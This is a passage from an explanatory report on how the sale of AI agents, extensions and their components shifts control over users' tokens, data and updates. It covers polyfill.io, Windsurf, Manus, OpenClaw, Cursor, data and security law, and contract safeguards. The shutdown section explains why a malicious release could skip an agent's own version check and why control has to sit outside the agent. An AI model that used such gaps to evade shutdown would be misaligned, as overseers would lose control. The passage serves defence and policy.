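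Honest sellers would lose money. An extension's users are most of what a buyer pays for, and if only 40% of them agreed to the change, Ana might get less than half her price. Some developers would abandon their extensions instead of selling them, which also leaves users without fixes, and others would hide the sale. But the rule would hurt dishonest buyers more, since they depend on users not noticing, while honest buyers can explain their plans and win people back. For an extension that can read every website, the rule seems justified despite sellers' losses. For one that changes the colour of a single recipe site, a notice would probably be enough.

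The rule would be least effective when someone buys an entire company. The publisher's account, name, staff and signing keys can all stay the same, so the store sees no transfer. The store could require publishers to report such sales and suspend those who don't. It could also ask questions when all of an account's administrators or payment details change within a few weeks. Neither measure would catch an undisclosed sale of shares in a holding company.

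### Limiting damage after a bad update

Some harmful updates will get through whatever the rules are, so it matters how much they can access. Instead of her own login, Carla could give her agent a credential that only files bug reports in one project and expires after a day. A thief could do very little with a stolen copy. The email tool postmark-mcp copied messages to a stranger, which it could not have done with a credential that could send only to approved addresses. But narrow credentials take effort to set up, and they require people to predict what an agent will do, when agents are useful partly because people don't have to predict everything.

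Chrome's and Firefox's stores both let publishers roll back to an earlier version, but that doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, so users need to be able to roll back themselves. Claude Code's standard installer lets users request any version by number and keeps at least the two newest on disk. If a harmful release is followed by two more, the last good version may be gone from the computer, and Carla would have to download it again. An install delay should never apply to a rollback, because returning to a version that people have used for months is usually urgent and comparatively safe.

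Rollback also can't recover what a harmful version has already taken. If that version copied Carla's passwords, she has to change them all, and if it emptied a wallet, the money is probably gone. She may also have to check the agent's recent work, because it could have added harmful code to her project that rollback wouldn't remove.

An emergency shutdown stops the software everywhere at once. Google can do this to an extension by disabling it in users' browsers. An employer can do something similar with Claude Code's maximum-version setting, but Claude Code checks its own version, so a malicious release could leave out the check.

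A dependable shutdown has to come from outside the agent. Carla's employer could block the agent's network access and cancel its credentials at each service it uses. The bug tracker would then reject the agent's requests whatever the new version tried. For this to work in an emergency at night, someone needs a list of those credentials and permission to cancel them without waiting for a meeting. That person's account also needs strong protection, because an attacker who got into it could shut down every agent in the company.

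## When an agent's maker or one of its components is sold

Carla's employer will probably cancel her agent's credentials if it learns of an attack. The employer is much less likely to cancel them when the agent's maker announces that it is joining a larger company and that nothing will change for customers. But the new owner gains at least as much power over Carla's agent as Boris gained over Tidy Tabs, and often more.

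### What the buyer gets

| What passes to the buyer | What the buyer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Signing keys and publisher accounts | Release versions that installed copies accept |
| Update servers and domain names | Choose the version, settings and instructions each copy receives |
| Stored conversations and files | Read what users gave the agent before the sale |
| Access tokens | Act in users' email, code and other accounts |
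| Contracts with model companies | Keep offering the same models, if those companies agree |

When Carla connected a hosted agent to her GitHub account, the maker received a token through OAuth, the same system that Cyberhaven's attacker abused. A buyer of the agent gets that token, along with the ID and secret that GitHub uses to recognise the app. GitHub still treats it as the same app, so Carla's approval carries over to a company she may never have heard of. If the agent instead keeps its tokens only on her laptop, the buyer would first have to release an update that collects them.

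How much control changes hands depends on the deal. Someone who buys a single skill gets only the power to change that skill, while the buyer of a hosted tool server may also get its users' tokens and data. If a buyer acquires all of a company's shares, the company keeps every key and token, and only the people in charge change. If a team leaves for another employer without taking any keys, the software may be left without people who know how to fix it. A transfer to a foundation puts the project under an organisation without shareholders, though somebody there still controls the releases.

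### The precedent of polyfill.io

Polyfill.io was a free service that helped old browsers display modern websites. Developers added one line to their pages, and each visitor's browser fetched a script from the service. Whoever controlled the domain name could run code on all those websites.

In February 2024 the company Funnull acquired the domain and the project's GitHub account. Andrew Betts, who had created the service but never owned the domain, publicly urged websites to remove the script. Cloudflare and Fastly, two companies that deliver web content, offered clean copies of it. On 25 June the security company Sansec reported that the script was redirecting some phone users to a betting site and that more than 100,000 websites embedded it. The harmful code ran only on certain phones at certain hours, and stayed inactive when it detected a site's administrator.

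Cloudflare then began replacing the script with its own copy on websites that used its network, and the registrar suspended the domain. When the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull in May 2025, it accused the company of buying the code and maliciously altering it.

Websites can usually protect themselves by listing a script's hash, so that browsers reject any other version. That didn't work for polyfill.io, which by design sent different code to different browsers. A hosted agent has a similar problem because its answers are supposed to vary.

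Many of the websites kept the script even though they had four months' warning and a free replacement. Some of their owners probably didn't know they were using it. The owners had no contract with the service, so nobody was obliged to tell them about the sale.

### Windsurf

Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, went through two of these deals in July 2025. Google hired its chief executive and some of its researchers and licensed its technology, without buying the company. Three days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy what remained. According to 虎嗅网's *260亿美元，“全华班”撑起全球AI编程估值最高公司* (2026), the purchase included the product, its intellectual property, more than 350 business customers and most of the team.

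On 2 June 2026 Windsurf became Devin Desktop through an ordinary automatic update. Cognition's *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* (2026) calls it "a new look for the product you already love" and promises the same plans, prices and extensions. But Cognition had also rewritten the local agent from scratch, and users, many of whom had not originally chosen Cognition, could keep the old one only until 1 July.

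In its *Devin Desktop FAQ*, Cognition gave business customers advance notice of the folders the program reads and the servers it contacts, and offered administrators an early build to test in the week before the change. Updates still come from addresses under windsurf.com and codeiumdata.com, which are named after the product's earlier brands, so Cognition must keep control of those domains for as long as installed copies rely on them.

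The FAQ also warns that some companies' security software allows programs by name, so it might block "Devin" where it had allowed "Windsurf". Such a block would give those companies an accidental chance to approve the change, but it would not happen if a buyer kept the old name.

The FAQ explains how settings and extensions move to the new program, but doesn't cover conversations from before the sale. The purchase isn't known to have harmed users. Without a buyer, users might have been left with an editor that had lost its leaders.

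### Manus

Manus is an agent that browses the web, writes code and produces documents on computers in the cloud. Meta bought it on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. In its announcement that day, Manus (2025) promised to keep selling subscriptions and operating from Singapore. Its chief executive, Xiao Hong, said the deal would not change "how Manus works or how decisions are made". The announcement contained nothing about users' data.

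Four months later, China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). By then Meta had already integrated Manus's operations (O'Melveny, *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus*, 2026). Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, suggests in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that the authorities were worried about losing technology, data and skilled staff, and saw Manus's earlier move from China to Singapore as an attempt to avoid regulation. This is an informed guess, since the commission's statement doesn't discuss any of these points.

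In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to phase the product out, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Users learned how the separation would affect them on 11 August, when Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete some users' data generated since the day of Meta's purchase. Manus said the deletion was to meet regulatory requirements in places it did not name, and that there had been no security incident.

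Affected users had 12 days to make a backup. Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026) explains that people with older accounts would lose any task they had created or updated since the purchase, along with the authorisations connecting Manus to other services. People who had joined or changed their email address since then would lose their whole account. Manus had no email address for users who had registered through Apple or Facebook, so those users had to rely on a message in the app.

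From 25 August, users could restore their backups. On 1 September, Manus (2026) announced that it was independent again under its founders, but it did not name its owners. 宋 (2026) reports in *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* that earlier shareholders, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, bought the company back.

Manus told users far more about leaving Meta than about joining it, probably because it had to delete their data. Even so, it didn't explain in these notices which data Meta had been able to see, or whether Meta had kept any. Nobody has documented misuse of that data. But if a user connected an email account in November 2025, Meta has since gained and lost control of that connection, possibly without the user approving either change.

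### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, joined OpenAI in February 2026, but OpenAI did not buy the project. He and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source, with OpenAI's support.

Steinberger was still at OpenAI in October, according to *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* (Cawley, 2026). The foundation exists and has other backers, including the software company Red Hat, which announced its support in September in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026). Updates have also continued. *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (InfoQ, 2026) describes a major version that changed how the program handles installation, memory, skills and security.

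Steinberger's move did not give OpenAI a store of OpenClaw users' conversations and tokens, because the program runs on users' own machines and normally stores that data there, though it also sends conversations to whichever model company the user has chosen. The main thing to check is who can publish new versions, renew the domain name and run the skill marketplace. A foundation makes it harder for one person to sell those powers, but its protection depends on its rules. If one maintainer can publish a release alone, the project is as easy to hijack as it would be under a company that allowed the same.

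### When a supplier objects to the buyer

A sale can also change an agent by driving away one of its suppliers. SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of the coding editor Cursor on 14 August 2026. Cursor (2026) told users that the deal would bring them more capable models at lower cost.

Two weeks later, OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice that it would stop supplying its models, with a proposed end date of 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) says that this was the longest notice the contract allowed, and that OpenAI can't be confident SpaceX will respect OpenAI's terms. In June 2025, when OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude with much shorter notice.

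Someone who chose Cursor for OpenAI's models may therefore have to switch models or editors, even if SpaceX changes nothing. On the day the sale closed, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks legal terms, also detected new terms that replaced arbitration with lawsuits under Texas law.

### What the law requires

| Rule | Must users hear about a new owner? | Must they consent again? |
|---|---|---|
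| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No, but the product must carry its manufacturer's name and contact details | No |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes, if a different company takes charge of their data | Sometimes |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy | No | Yes, before the buyer uses old data in ways that break the old promises |
| Foreign-investment review | No, only the government | No |
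| Chrome Web Store policy of 2026 | No, only about changes in data handling | The new disclosure duty doesn't require it |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Under Article 22, anyone else who substantially modifies a product and supplies it takes on a manufacturer's duties, at least for the part they changed. So if Tidy Tabs is a commercial product, Boris can't release his version and leave Ana responsible for it. Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027.

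Its reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe security incident has occurred, and must also inform affected users. If a thief released a harmful version from Ana's account, she would probably have to report it. She wouldn't have to report selling the account to Boris, because a sale isn't a security incident. A manufacturer that shuts down and can no longer meet its duties must tell users beforehand if it can, but the act doesn't require a warning when a new publisher takes over.

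The act's coverage of agents also has gaps. It covers software that people install and the remote services their software needs, but it may not cover a service people use only through a website. Open-source projects that nobody runs commercially are mostly exempt. A foundation that supports open-source software for commercial use has lighter duties than a manufacturer, and OpenClaw's foundation may fall into this category.

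The GDPR comes closest to requiring notice of a sale. If the buyer takes over the data as its new controller (the company that decides how the data is used), Article 14 requires the buyer to identify itself to users and explain why it is using their data, normally within a month. But if the buyer purchases the company's shares, the controller stays the same, and the sale alone doesn't trigger this duty. Whether Carla is told about the new owner could therefore depend on how the parties structured the sale, which they may have decided for tax reasons.

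Whether a buyer needs fresh consent under the GDPR depends on the legal ground for using the data. Consent is one of several grounds, and a company that needs the data to provide a service Carla ordered can rely on the contract instead. If a company relies on consent, the EU's data-protection authorities say in their guidance that the original request must have named any other controller that wants to rely on that consent. A buyer that takes over the data usually won't have been named, so it would have to ask again.

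In 2014, when Facebook was buying WhatsApp, the FTC wrote to both companies that WhatsApp's privacy promises would survive the sale. The companies would need users' affirmative consent to use existing data in a way that materially broke those promises. For data collected later, the FTC recommended letting users opt out of changes, or at least telling them that they could stop using WhatsApp. This protects users only to the extent of the original promises. Many privacy policies already say that user data may pass to a buyer, so the transfer itself usually breaks no promise.

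Foreign-investment review protects national interests, and it may help or harm users as a side effect. Neither the Chinese nor the US government asks users whether they accept the buyer as part of this review. China's Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021, require the parties to file before a foreign investor takes control of certain sensitive businesses. Zhou describes three stages of review that can take 105 business days in total, or longer in special cases, and notes that the authorities can order the parties to undo a completed deal. Since 2018, the equivalent US committee has been able to review even some minority investments in businesses that hold sensitive personal data.

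Chrome's 2026 rules require disclosure and also prohibit extensions from collecting data that isn't strictly necessary for their single stated purpose. The buyer of a dark-mode extension therefore can't start selling browsing histories just by announcing it. The policy doesn't cover agents outside Chrome's store.

So Carla usually has no right to know that her agent has a new owner, and she is even less likely to have a right to refuse that owner's updates. A large customer may be able to get both rights by contract.

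### Contract terms for a change of control

*Advance notice.* The maker could promise to tell customers at least 30 days before a sale takes effect. Companies will resist giving notice during negotiations, because a leak can ruin a deal, but most large purchases have a gap between signing and closing when they could give it. Cursor's users knew about its partnership with SpaceX in April, four months before the sale closed. The term would delay parties who want to sign and close on the same day, which could be dangerous for a company that is running out of money. A fair version might allow a shorter period in that case, as long as the buyer doesn't release updates or open stored data until it ends.

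In its deal with Windsurf, Google hired the chief executive without buying the company, so a change-of-ownership clause that covered only a purchase of shares would not have applied. A better clause would also cover the sale of the product, the transfer of its signing keys or domain names, and the departure of most of its maintainers.

*A right to freeze updates.* Customers could keep the last version from before the sale for, say, 90 days while they assess the new owner. The maker would have to keep that version available and its servers compatible with it. This would be a real change for Cognition, which treats every release except the latest as deprecated and no longer offers installers for previous ones.

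Any security fixes for the frozen version would come from the new owner. The Cyber Resilience Act should help from December 2027, because it requires manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. A customer could then accept small, easily inspected fixes and postpone everything else. A hosted agent is harder to freeze because the old version runs on the new owner's servers. Its customers instead need a way to leave with their data. When Manus had to provide one, it built a tool for exporting and restoring data.

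*Revocation of tokens at closing.* The maker would cancel every token its users had granted, and the buyer would have to ask them for access again. The services that issued the tokens would also have to cancel them, because a copy stored elsewhere would still work after the maker deleted its own.

The main drawback of making users reconnect their services after a sale is lost time. If a company has 200 developers who each connected five services, and reconnecting one takes two minutes, the company needs about 33 hours in total. Scheduled tasks would also fail until somebody noticed. Reconnecting seems worthwhile for access to source code and email, especially as some people would discover connections they no longer need, but it probably isn't for a token that can only read a public calendar.

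Manus's separation from Meta came close to this, since it deleted some users' connections. But those users could restore them from a backup, so they didn't necessarily have to reconsider each one.

The contract could require an independent reviewer to co-sign every release for the first 90 days after a sale. Eight of the nine extensions whose waiting times are known turned harmful within 90 days of changing owners. A buyer could wait until day 91 to make harmful changes, but running the extension without them until then costs money and gives users some months of useful service.

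The co-signer would have to answer urgent requests at night and accept some liability for its mistakes. A bank might pay for this, but a developer who gives away a tab organiser couldn't afford to. A co-signer also can't control what happens on a hosted agent's servers unless the servers run only signed software and prompts.

All four terms are hard to enforce. A buyer who acquires only a domain name or a code repository may never become a party to the seller's contracts. The seller should therefore have to make any buyer accept the same terms, and pay damages if it doesn't. This would still do little against a buyer like Funnull, and most of the websites that used polyfill.io had no contract to enforce. Stores and code registries could cover more people by putting such terms in the rules that every publisher accepts.

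### The case against strict rules

Most software eventually loses its original maintainer, and a sale can be the best outcome for users. Particle's developer was short of time and faced a complete rewrite, and Windsurf needed a new owner after losing its leaders. If strict rules lead owners to abandon software instead of selling it, its domain may expire, and a stranger can register it for a few dollars without dealing with the owner. Polyfill.io's buyer could have acquired the domain that way.

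Strict rules would also favour large companies. Meta can wait 30 days and pay for lawyers and an outside reviewer, but two volunteers taking over an abandoned tool server probably can't. Developers might respond by selling only to big buyers, or by disguising sales as licences and job offers.

There is also little evidence about how often sales of agents go wrong. Users of Windsurf, Manus and OpenClaw have faced new names, deleted data and new leadership, but none of these deals is known to have led to data theft or a malicious update. Even counting Cursor, four companies and projects are far too few to estimate the risk, and all four were prominent enough for journalists to watch. The extension record suggests that the danger is greater in small sales that nobody reports.

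These objections are strongest against rules that treat every sale alike. Telling users about a new owner is a small burden and should be standard for any software that updates itself. Cancelling tokens and delaying updates are larger burdens, so they make sense mainly for agents that can read private messages, run commands or spend money.
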